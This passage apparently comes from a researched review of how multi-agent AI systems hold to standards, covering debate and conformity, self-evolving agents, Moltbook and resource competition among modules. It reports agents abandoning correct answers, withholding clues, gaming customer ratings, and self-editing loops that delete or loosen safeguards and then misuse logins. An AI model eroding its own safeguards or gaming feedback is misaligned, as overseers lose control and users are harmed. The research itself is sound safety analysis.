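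Real agents also do not always behave as the theorem predicts. Choi and colleagues describe average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, which fits most of their tests. But on formal logic questions, Qwen's average fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth, and Llama's average on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% in a single round. Agents in the theorem only count answers, while language models also read the arguments, which can raise or lower their accuracy.

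### When agents give in to the majority

Discussion often makes a group's answers worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, Llama and Mistral. They compared each group's majority answer before and after two rounds of discussion. Discussion lowered the scores of all ten groups on common-sense questions, seven on a broad knowledge test, and four on school mathematics. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on the knowledge test, in a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents. But on the same test, the group with one agent of each kind improved from 57.8% to 63.4%.

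Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

Debates can fail without an agent giving in. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failures by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer appeared during the debate but the final step did not select it.

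Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, give a condition under which a group can recover from a wrong majority. Their model has three main quantities:

- c is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees will state the majority's answer instead of its own.
- a is the probability that an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
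- γ measures how much visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting moves away from it.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents with the right answer lose members at rate ca, because some stay silent and then change their minds. They gain members at rate (1 − c)γ, because others speak up and cause the majority to reconsider. The minority grows if the second rate is larger, which requires c to be below

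c* = γ/(γ + a).

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, a group can recover as long as its dissenters stay silent less than about 55% of the time.

The researchers tested this on nine models in August and September 2026. They divided the clues to a problem among several agents, so that the group could find the answer only by sharing them. To measure private answers, they asked each agent the same question separately and told it that nobody would see the reply. As predicted, groups gained less from discussion the further c rose above c*, though this relation was unclear on one of the three other benchmarks. Telling agents to be honest reduced silence and increased the gain, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect.

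Reasoning models stayed silent less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily, which lowered c*. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those the group needed. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in the same models, the groups gained more from discussion. A developer who upgrades every agent in a team to a better reasoner could end up with a team that corrects itself less. However, the experiments used short discussions among identical agents, and a model's private answer may not be what it "really" believes.

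### Conditions that favour the right answer

Discussion can beat voting only if something gives right answers an advantage over wrong ones. To show how large the benefit could be, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in any right answer an agent produced. After five rounds, Qwen's average score was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the majority, which requires no answer key, the score was 75.2%, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from voting without discussion.

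Agents could instead give more weight to confident answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer then tends to rise, if confidence goes with correctness. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that confidence scores are unreliable and may make conformity worse. Training is another option. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that if training makes an agent's critiques favour the right answer, the agent's belief in that answer will rise over the early rounds, with diminishing returns. A developer would have to check against known answers that confidence does go with correctness, or that the critiques do favour the right answer.

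*When Debate Helps* (2026) divides the problem into two parts. At least one agent must propose a right answer, and the final choice must depend on verifying the proposals, not on how many agents repeat each one. This fits the failures in which a right answer appeared and was then lost. In the billing team, a program could run the tests on every proposed patch and keep one that passes, even if only one agent supports it.

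Agents can also use discussion to share evidence. Choi and colleagues gave every agent the same question and no private information, so the agents had little evidence to share. In the experiments by Mansuri and colleagues, each agent had clues that the others lacked, and a vote before the discussion could not combine them. The billing team's agents also often hold different information, since the tester has seen the error log and the planner has read the customer's request. They stand to gain more from sharing these records than from exchanging opinions about a patch they have all read.

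### Correcting departures from values

Nearly all this evidence concerns questions with known answers. One of the seven tests used by Choi and colleagues comes closer to measuring values. In it, models choose which of two responses is more helpful or harmless, and their choices are compared with human labels. Qwen scored 48.7% by voting and 50.7% after five rounds of discussion. Random guessing would score 50%, so neither method matched people's preferences much better than chance.

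A model asked to remove harmful or biased content from its own answer tends to settle on a stable version. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the instructions, which activate moral concepts inside the model and reduce its uncertainty. But a stable answer can still be bad, and Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, found that such correction is superficial and relies on shortcuts in the training text. Models could recognise that their output was immoral but struggled to identify what made it immoral.

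Discussion can also shift values in a consistent direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then after discussing it with one or two copies of itself. All six found direct harm more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a rating above any given level rose by about 80%. Ratings of indirect harm, such as pulling a switch, did not change significantly.

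Under the assumptions of the martingale theorem, the judgements of identical agents should not have shifted in either direction on average. They did shift, and a developer who had tested only the single model would not have known. Whether the shift was for the worse depends on the standard used to judge it. A utilitarian might welcome it, while a hospital that forbids its staff to sacrifice one patient for others would not.

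When the agents are different models, the outcome may depend on which of them changes its answer more readily. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated by answering at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six disputes and Gemini in 412, so when they resolved a disagreement, they almost always settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to adopt the other models' verdicts, and the speaking order strongly affected the results. Whoever sets the order therefore has some control over the group's moral judgements, even if no agent is in charge.

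Some values can be checked with tests that provide outside evidence. If the law forbids storing card numbers in a log, a program can search the log for them and give the coder a failed test to fix. It is harder to write a test of whether the company's payment reminders are fair to customers who have fallen behind, and people may disagree about the answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the disputes on which the forum's human commenters disagreed most, so the models had no accepted verdict to correct themselves towards.

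## Recalibration and drift from the original standard

Recalibration is feedback that responds to a trend over weeks or months, whereas voting and discussion settle individual answers. The billing team might audit a sample of patches every month, count how many break a company rule, and rewrite the reviewer's instructions if the number has risen.

Let x be the percentage of patches that break a rule. Suppose x rises by d points a month, and each audit removes a fraction k of the departure it finds. Suppose also that the auditor's idea of the rules is off by b points, so that it sees a departure of x − b instead of x. Next month's value is then

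x + d − k(x − b),

and x settles at b + d/k. If d is 1 and k is 0.5, an accurate auditor holds violations at 2%. An auditor that has come to accept violations in 5% of patches holds them at 7%, and still reports only 2%. Stronger corrections shrink d/k, but they do nothing about b. If the auditor learns the rules from code the team has already approved, b keeps growing and the team's behaviour follows it.

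### From measurement to action

Feedback also needs a path from the component that detects a departure to one that can correct it. Suppose a departure x follows the equation x' = x + u, where x' is the rate at which x changes and u is a correction. Without a correction, x grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time, so a departure of 0.01 becomes about 1.5 after five units. One component, the actor, sets u but cannot measure x, while another, the observer, measures x but cannot act.

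A schedule of corrections planned in advance would not work, because two runs that start 0.01 apart would receive the same corrections and the gap between them would still grow to 1.5. If the observer can send x to the actor, the actor can set u = −2x. The equation then becomes x' = −x, and the departure shrinks by 63% per unit of time. A message between two components is enough here, as long as both treat x = 0 as the standard.

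Shih-Ho Wang and Edward Davison published a general theorem about such cases in 1973. In their setting, a vector x follows x' = Ax + ΣBᵢuᵢ, and controller i receives only the measurement yᵢ = Cᵢx. The simplest local feedback sets uᵢ = Kᵢyᵢ, which changes the system's matrix to A + ΣBᵢKᵢCᵢ. The eigenvalues of this matrix, called modes, determine which patterns of departure grow and which die out. A decentralised fixed mode is an eigenvalue that stays the same for every choice of Kᵢ.

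According to the theorem, controllers with memory cannot move a fixed mode either, but they can move all the other modes arbitrarily close to any chosen values (complex values must come in conjugate pairs). Local linear controllers can therefore stabilise the system if and only if every fixed mode decays on its own. In the example, the actor has no measurement and the observer has no effect, so the sum is zero and the growing mode is fixed. A single controller that could both measure x and set u would have no fixed mode.

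Alavian and Rotkowitz (2017), in *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures*, point out that the 1973 paper proved only the first steps and stated the rest without proof. They supply a full proof and extend the theorem to any arrangement of which controller receives which measurement. They also note that non-linear or time-varying controllers may leave fewer modes fixed.

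The theorem is a useful analogy for language models, though it applies only to linear systems with fixed equations, and nobody can write down the matrix A for a billing team's values. A support agent might read complaints that payment reminders are going to customers who have already paid, while the coder, who could fix the fault, never sees the complaints. Engineers can look for such gaps by asking, for each kind of departure, which component would notice it and whether its report reaches one that can act.

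### Who can read and change the standard

The observer in the example knows what x should be. A real system has to store that standard somewhere, and the most important question is whether its components can change it.

| Location of the standard | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgement, consulted while the system runs | People | Slow and expensive |
| A protected copy that components can read but not edit | The owner | Goes out of date and misses new cases |
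| Prompts, memories or weights that the components edit | The components | Can move along with the behaviour it should correct |

*Qualixar OS* (2026), a design for software that runs teams of agents, uses the first two locations. Its agents improve through repeated rounds of design, judging and learning, but the security policy runs outside that loop, so learning cannot modify it. The judges' criteria change only with a person's approval. After five rounds, or once spending reaches three times the budget, the loop stops and a person reviews the result.

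With the third location, the standard and the behaviour may change together. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists this as an open problem because safety evaluation becomes unreliable when systems and their evaluators evolve together. In the formula above, b would no longer be constant, and the system's own audits could not detect the change.

A component may also recalibrate well to the wrong standard. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated a bacterium-like body steered by a controller with at most 20 parameters. Controllers lasted longer near food, and mutated copies of surviving controllers replaced those that expired. In one world, the controllers came to push constantly backward, which kept the body just inside the feeding zone without using its sensors. In another, Shkolnikov reversed a sensor and the controllers learned a new response. They had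 adapted to whatever kept them running, which was not always the steering he intended. He proposes keeping authority and hard constraints outside the adaptive part, but did not test this.

### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that agents cannot preserve a standard if they learn only from one another. They say no society of agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human correction, and unchanging safety, a limit they call the self-evolution trilemma.

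They first express the standard as a probability distribution π\* over all possible texts. π\*(z) is the probability that text z should have under human safety criteria, and nearly all the probability lies within a set S of safe texts. If Pₜ is the distribution the agents learn from in round t, its departure from the standard is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ π\*(z) · log(π\*(z)/Pₜ(z)).

D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if the agents rarely produce texts that the standard makes common.

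Second, in a round of learning, the agents generate text, possibly filter it by a rule that depends only on their current state, and draw N samples. Each agent then retrains to make those samples as probable as possible.

The third step is the isolation condition. Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents in round t. The system is isolated if

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π\*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ),

meaning that once Θₜ is known, the standard has no further influence on the next state. Whatever the agents know about the standard, they knew at the start.

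The data processing inequality then gives the fourth step. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing data cannot add information about something the processor can no longer consult, just as a photocopy cannot show detail that is missing from the original. Therefore

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ).

The last step concerns rare safe behaviour. A behaviour with probability p is absent from N independent samples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 0.001, it is absent from 1,000 samples 37% of the time and from 5,000 samples 0.7% of the time. When it is absent, that round's training does not directly maintain it. Wang and colleagues conclude that its probability tends to fall and the lost probability goes to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones. Both shifts increase D.

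Sampling can eliminate rare behaviours, and larger samples may only delay this. If training simply reproduces the frequencies in each sample, a behaviour missing from one sample never returns. Under that assumption, a behaviour that starts at a frequency of 0.001 disappears within ten rounds about 84% of the time with 1,000 samples per round, and about 42% with 5,000. The billing team could lose a refusal it needs once in a thousand patches this way, even though nobody rejected it.

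### What the inequality leaves open

Under the inequality, information about the standard cannot grow, but it can stay constant. Suppose the company stores its rule book on a disk that the agents can read but not overwrite, and then sends nothing new into the system. The system is isolated, but the disk holds as much information about the standard in round 1,000 as in round one. In the model used by Wang and colleagues, every agent retrains in every round and nothing stays fixed, but an isolated system does not have to work that way.

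An agent can also have information about the standard without obeying it. An agent that always did the opposite of what the rules require would still carry full information about them. Mutual information is useful here only if the standard is uncertain, for example if people might hold any one of several standards. If π\* is a single fixed distribution, its mutual information with the agents' state is zero from the start and cannot decrease.

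The claim that safety decays therefore rests on two further assumptions:

- **Low coverage.** There is a set of safe texts to which the standard gives at least some probability δ, while the system gives that set and similar texts a combined probability of at most c/N, for some constant c.
- **Locality of maintenance.** If neither the set nor similar texts appear in a sample, the set's expected probability after training is at most (1 − η) times its previous value, plus a remainder term. Here η is a number between 0 and 1.

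Low coverage means that the system already neglects something the standard asks for. If the system matches the standard at the start, coverage can be low only for behaviours that the standard itself makes very rare. Locality means that training on quite different texts cannot preserve a behaviour. But a model trained to refuse one kind of dangerous request may well keep refusing others, and how far this generalisation extends has to be measured.

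Without locality, the average need not fall. When training reproduces sample frequencies, a rare behaviour disappears in many runs but becomes more common in those where it survives, so its expected probability stays at 0.001. The probability is a martingale, like the beliefs of the debating agents in the previous section. A developer could also prevent the loss by adding stored examples of rare safe behaviour to every sample, which requires no human once the system is running.

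The inequality does rule out learning anything new about the standard. If data protection law changes after the company leaves, the agents cannot learn the new requirements by talking among themselves. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the same inequality to a single model that trains on its own output, and concludes only that the loop produces no new information about its target. Outside data or checks against true answers can add new information.

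*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also makes a weaker claim than the trilemma. When an agent produces its own training data and evaluator, a guarantee proved for ordinary learning is no longer certified, but it may still hold, weaken gradually or break. This loop can stabilize if the agent's changes shift its data only slightly. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a loop can preserve safety without any human input.

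Some of the remedies that Wang and colleagues suggest are protected copies. One is a verifier that filters the agents' text against fixed rules. Another is to compare the agents periodically with the original model and partially reset them if they have drifted too far from it. Wang and colleagues present these as outside intervention, but a developer could install both before closing the system. Nobody can write π\* down or sample from it, so the comparison has to use a substitute such as the original model, and any flaws in that model become part of the standard.

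### Two closed systems over 20 rounds

Wang and colleagues also ran two closed systems built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the first, a questioner wrote questions, a solver trained on them, and feedback from the solver then trained the questioner. In the second, one agent per round discussed a topic with all the others and stored a summary in memory, with no retraining.

The researchers tested the agents in each of 20 rounds. They combined 50 harmful requests with an automated attack designed to overcome refusals, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether each attack succeeded. They also scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and measured truthfulness on 817 questions.

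| Measure | Questioner and solver | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | Rose steadily over the 20 rounds | Rose more slowly |
| Harmfulness of replies | Rose from 3.6 to 4.1 | Rose less |
| Truthfulness | Fell consistently | Fell faster |
| Changes between rounds | Larger swings | Steadier |

Safety got worse in both systems, as the theory predicts, but the experiment does not show that isolation was the cause. It compared the two closed systems with each other, not with a similar system that had human feedback or a protected copy. Ordinary training can also weaken safety. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can do so. The scores also do not show whether the lost behaviour was rare and missing from the samples. The model was already easy to attack at the beginning, with a harmfulness score of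 3.6 out of 5.

### Moltbook and its human users

The other evidence for the trilemma comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Wang and colleagues call "a representative closed multi-agent ecosystem". They describe agents that joined an invented lobster religion, "Crustafarianism", instead of questioning it. Other agents applauded a post by the account WinWard that urged machines to break free of human control, or added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. Wang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not measure how often such behaviour occurred or whether it became more common.

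Moltbook was always open to humans. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and concludes that the agents are "not fully autonomous". The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news outlet 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some posts may come from humans imitating agents.

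*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to estimate how much people intervened. Many agents wake on a fixed schedule of four hours or more, so Li took regular gaps between posts to suggest autonomy and irregular gaps to suggest human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. The first account to post about Crustafarianism had irregular timing. WinWard was one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of all comments. When several of these four accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which Li attributes to a bot farm.

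The timing of posts is weak evidence of human involvement in any single account, because an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. Timing also did not match two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of the posts and the characteristics of the owners. Li therefore relied on a 44-hour shutdown to validate the method, but describes it inconsistently. One passage says that human-operated agents came back first, and another says that scheduled agents resumed before their owners returned. Humans were clearly involved in Moltbook, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

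Each agent's output on Moltbook became less varied over time, as the theory of lost rare behaviour would suggest, and the agents became slightly more similar to one another. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) report this in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, for which they collected 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June 2026 and analysed 30,076 regularly active agents. People were configuring and steering these agents, so isolation from people cannot be the whole explanation. The study measured novelty, not safety, and an agent can be repetitive without being harmful.

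The kind of human input seemed to matter more than the amount. Interviews with 11 users and a survey of 53 suggested that agents stayed more varied when their users valued novelty, supplied broad material and changed it when the output became repetitive. Frequent intervention alone did not distinguish these users from the others. They recalibrated their agents by noticing when the output departed from the variety they valued and adjusting the material in response.

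### Safety loss in agents that modify themselves

Better evidence comes from experiments that measure an agent's safety before and after it modifies itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and found problems in all four.

Models that trained on tasks they had written themselves gradually became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. After a coding agent stored lessons in memory from three rounds of ordinary software work, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Agents that built tools for one task and reused them in a riskier one behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models.

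In the workflow test, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how a coding system combined its steps, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow produced three solutions and combined them into one answer. The combining step favoured detailed solutions, and for a harmful request, the most detailed solution could also be the most dangerous. Although this workflow looked harmless, it made the system less safe than a single attempt at an answer did.

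An agent can also become unsafe suddenly. A simulated customer service agent behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. A monthly audit could miss such a change for weeks. The agent received regular feedback, but only from customers' ratings, which didn't measure whether it followed the company's refund policy.

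The repairs only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original score.

In SEABench, Das and colleagues paired each evolving agent with an otherwise identical one that could not modify itself, because a before-and-after comparison cannot always show which change caused a failure. They built 48 sequences in which an agent first learns from ordinary assistant tasks and then faces a situation where the lesson no longer applies. For instance, an agent that had learned to give complete answers might later disclose access details that the recipient did not need. The tests used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

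The evolving agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. However, every combination of model and type of change also produced safety failures that the judges traced to earlier updates. Because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the evolving agent failed and its twin stayed safe, the results show that useful lessons can cause later harm, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. Kimi K2.5 was the judge throughout, including when it was the model under test.

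### Safeguards that disappear one at a time

Developers often add a gate that tests each modification and rejects bad ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that if a gate classifies changes as safe or unsafe and its risk of approving a harmful change is δ, its chance of approving a good one is at most C · δ^β, where C and β are positive constants. To keep the total risk finite over an endless series of changes, δ must shrink towards zero, and the approval rate for good changes shrinks with it.

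A gate can also miss a loss of safety because the remaining safeguards hide it. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents that edit their own instructions and keep an edit if it improves their score on a batch of tasks. In one setting, four safeguards kept an agent from using another person's login. One named the owner of each login, and another told the agent to check that the owner was the person making the request. Either of these was enough on its own, so deleting one caused almost no visible harm.

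The researchers ran 411 such loops, most of which proposed deleting one safeguard at a time. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, a gate that accepted any higher score approved 48% of the deletions in the login setting, mostly because of chance differences between batches. Five of its six loops ended without adequate protection. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement approved 4%, and none of its six loops lost protection.

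The stricter gate failed when the safeguards made the agent less useful. In a simulated computer operations service with a tight limit on steps, the agent completed 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards therefore brought real gains, and 7 of 12 loops lost protection under the stricter gate. Larger batches made the problem worse because they let the gate detect smaller gains. In a version where one safeguard had a moderate cost, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed protected, while all six with 40-task batches lost protection.

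Checking for harm directly did not always solve the problem. One gate examined every potentially harmful task in its batch and still approved three deletions. The resulting agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused logins in 57.5% of runs when given the same instructions.

Two measures did preserve the overlapping safeguards. The first made the safety text read-only, which is the simplest form of a protected copy, and the second accepted a change only if the agent stayed safe after any single safeguard was removed. However, most of these loops used deliberate deletions. When a language model was free to rewrite the instructions, it rarely deleted a safeguard and instead loosened the checks within the safeguards. Tested one at a time, the rewritten safeguards let harm through in 19 percentage points more cases than the originals. Of the 177 predictions the researchers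 registered, 113 held and 49 failed.

Keeping a safety rule's wording does not guarantee that agents will follow it. In three further runs, an optimiser called GEPA left every safety rule intact while rewriting other instructions, yet two of the three resulting agents misused logins when they ran on a weaker model. The billing team's owner would therefore need to repeat the safety tests after switching to a cheaper model, even if the rule book had not changed.

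## Competition among components for resources

When components compete for resources, correction happens as part of the system's normal operation. The owner of the billing team might divide a fixed computing budget among the agents each week according to their results. A coding agent whose patches caused trouble would then get less computing time the following week, even if no reviewer had rejected them.

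Whether this keeps the team aligned depends on how the owner measures results, and on which agent pays when one agent's work damages another's.

### Harm as an internal cost

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares training on human feedback to a city without property rights, where the police must settle every dispute. It draws on the economists Ronald Coase, Armen Alchian and Steven Cheung to propose that designers instead choose the boundaries between modules and the rules of exchange so that each module does best by behaving well.

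In this design, five modules share a fixed budget. They handle exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, and each supports some of the others and restrains some. Suppose a user asks a question, and an invented but plausible answer would satisfy the user with little computing. Chai expects the following chain of events:

1. The knowledge module finds that the answer conflicts with its records and imposes a cost on the adaptation module, which helped to take the shortcut.
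2. The rules module finds a breach of consistency and imposes a cost on the exploration module, which produced the invention.
3. The reasoning module, which the shortcut bypassed, signals that it could have produced a true answer with more resources.
4. In later rounds, inventing answers becomes more expensive than working them out.

The first step works only if the knowledge module has a record that contradicts the invented answer. When the module has nothing on the subject, it cannot detect a conflict, and an honest answer also takes the most work. Chai acknowledges a different failure, in which all the modules settle on bland, noncommittal answers because these take little work and conflict with nothing. The paper also leaves the choice of values to the designer and requires permanent human oversight.

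### The payoff and the update rule

A second paper puts the idea into mathematical form. Chai (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs*, considers N modules over T rounds. Module i receives a share aᵢ of the budget, and the shares add up to 1. Its value vᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how useful it is for the current task. The system's payoff in a round is

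P = Σ aᵢvᵢ + λ Σ Wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ.

The first sum is what the modules contribute separately, and the second covers their effects on one another. Wᵢⱼ, an entry in the interaction matrix W, lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if module j's activity helps module i and negative if it interferes. The number λ sets how much these effects matter and cannot exceed 1/(2N).

After each round, every module receives a score

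rᵢ = vᵢ + λ Σ Wᵢⱼaⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other modules j. The multiplicative update then changes its share from aᵢ to

aᵢ · exp(ηrᵢ)/Z.

Here η is the learning rate, and Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to 1. Suppose a task module that writes answers is worth 0.6, a rules module that checks them is worth 0.5, and the modules do not affect each other. If each starts with a 50% share and η is 0.1, the task module's share rises to 50.25% after one round.

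Chai judges each way of dividing the budget by its regret. Regret is the total payoff of the best fixed division in hindsight, minus the total payoff earned. If the two modules keep these values, the best division gives everything to the task module and earns 0.6 a round. Equal shares earn 0.55 a round, so their regret after 500 rounds is 25.

| Method | How it divides the budget | Claimed growth of regret |
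|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal shares in every round | T |
| Gated | A gate predicts the best shares from features of the input | T^(2/3) |
| Competitive | The multiplicative update | √(T log N) |

For five modules and a million rounds, these rates come to 1,000,000, 10,000 and about 1,270, ignoring constant factors. Chai concludes that decentralised competition works better than central estimation, because the losses from interaction arise only once the modules are running.

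However, any advantage of the competitive method comes from better information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decentralisation. The competitive method has access to W and, after each round, to every module's value, while the gate uses features of the input and gets no feedback about interactions. The update also needs every module's score to calculate Z, so one program could run the whole competition from a central ledger.

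Both of Chai's papers are preprints. The regret paper gives proof sketches instead of full proofs, and neither paper reports an experiment.

### Which module pays for harm

Wᵢⱼ is the effect of module j on module i, so the score rᵢ falls when other modules harm module i. The fabricated-answer example requires a score that falls when module i harms other modules, but that harm does not affect rᵢ.

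Suppose the exploration module interferes with the knowledge module, but not the reverse. Both are worth 0.5 and have equal shares of the budget, and λ is 0.25. The knowledge module's score is 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, while the exploration module's stays at 0.5. The update therefore moves budget from the knowledge module to the exploration module, even though the exploration module caused the interference.

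If W is symmetric, so that each module affects the other equally, both are penalized. To penalize only the source of the harm, the designer would have to replace Wᵢⱼ with Wⱼᵢ in the score. Even then, because W is fixed, the penalty would depend on how active the modules are, not on what they do. An exploration module with a given share would receive the same penalty for an honest answer as for an invented one.

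### Gaps in the proofs

The claimed √T rate relies on the payoff being concave in the shares. When the payoff is concave, small changes that each increase it lead to the best division. Chai argues that the payoff is concave because λ is small. But the first sum in the payoff is linear, so the interactions alone determine whether the payoff is concave, however weak they are.

If two modules only compete, with W₁₂ = W₂₁ = −1, and a is the first module's share, the interaction term is −2λa(1 − a). Its second derivative is 4λ, which is positive, so the payoff is convex and is highest when one module gets everything.

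The update can move almost all of the budget to the less valuable module. Suppose the task module is worth 0.6 and the rules module 0.5, and λ is 0.25, the highest value allowed for two modules. If a is the task module's share of the budget, its score exceeds the rules module's by 0.5a − 0.15. When its share is below 30%, the task module has the lower score and keeps losing budget until it has almost none.

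A bad start is enough to cause this. Suppose the modules begin with equal shares and η is 0.1. If the task module is worth 0 and the rules module 1 for ten rounds, the task module's share falls to 26%. Even if its value then returns to 0.6 permanently, its share will not recover. The system ends up earning about 0.5 a round instead of 0.6, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Chai's theorem uses a smaller learning rate for longer runs, so the bad start would have to last on the order of √T rounds, but the later loss would still grow with T.

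Chai also claims that if values stay constant, each module's share of the budget becomes proportional to its marginal contribution, the extra payoff from a little more budget. But at the best division, all modules that receive any budget must have equal marginal contributions, because otherwise moving budget from one to another would raise the payoff. Shares proportional to these contributions would therefore be equal, and the best shares usually are not.

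Suppose the task and rules modules help each other, with W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1 and λ still at 0.25. The best division gives 60% to the task module and 40% to the rules module. At that point, a little more budget for either would raise the payoff at the same rate, 0.8. The update instead settles at 70% and 30%, where the payoff is 0.675 rather than 0.68, because each module's score omits its effect on the other. Counting each pair of modules once in the payoff, instead of twice, would remove this discrepancy, but two competing modules would still produce a valley in the payoff.

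### How a rules module starves

The update can also remove a safeguard while working exactly as intended. If the task module is again worth 0.6 and the rules module 0.5, with no interaction, equal starting shares and a learning rate of 0.1, each round multiplies the ratio of the rules module's share to the task module's share by exp(−0.01). After t rounds, the rules module holds 1/(1 + exp(0.01t)) of the budget.

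| Rounds | Share of the rules module |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |

The competitive method succeeds as measured by regret, which is about 7 after 500 rounds, compared with 25 for equal shares, and hardly grows after that. It does this by taking away nearly all of the rules module's budget.

A lower learning rate delays the result. Under Chai's theorem, the rate would be about 0.037 for a run of 500 rounds, and the rules module would end with 13%. For 10,000 rounds, the rate would be about 0.008, and the module would end with 0.02%.

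Recovery is also slow. Suppose data protection law changes after round 500, and from then on the rules module is worth 0.6 and the task module 0.5. The rules module would need another 500 rounds to regain half of the budget. Until then, it would have few resources to check answers against the new law.

Interactions could help the rules module recover if the designer gave it a large enough bonus. This bonus is λ times the benefit the rules module gets from the task module's activity. When the task module holds nearly the whole budget, the rules module recovers only if the bonus is greater than the 0.1 gap in value. With five modules, λ cannot exceed 0.1, so neither can the bonus. No choice of W could then restore a rules module whose measured value is more than 0.1 below the dominant module's.

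### The 5% floor and the measurement of value

Chai suggests that a designer could keep every module's share from falling below 5% of the budget. In the starvation example, the rules module would reach this floor after about 295 rounds and stay there. If the two values then swapped, the module would need about 295 rounds to return to half the budget, however long it had been at the floor.

A floor that gives 5% of the budget to a module worth 0.1 less than the best one reduces performance by 0.005 a round, so regret against the best unrestricted division again grows in proportion to T. A designer who sets a floor deliberately gives up some measured performance to keep a safeguard, and the competition itself provides no reason to do so.

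A 5% floor may also be too low. If checking every answer takes 10% of the budget, a rules module at the floor can check only half of them. The right level also depends on the number of modules. With five modules, a 5% floor lets one of them hold up to 80% of the budget, but with 20 it fixes every share at 5% and leaves nothing to compete for.

In Chai's proposal, the human designer sets the floor, along with the modules and the initial links between them. People also watch for warning signs, including a rules module whose share falls to almost nothing. The floor has to be outside the modules' control, like the read-only safety text in the previous section, because a competition that rewarded higher scores could otherwise remove it as an inefficiency.

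Someone must also decide what vᵢ measures. Chai bases the scores on the system's observations of performance instead of the modules' reports, so a module cannot raise its score by claiming to be useful. This works only if the observations are accurate, which the paper assumes.

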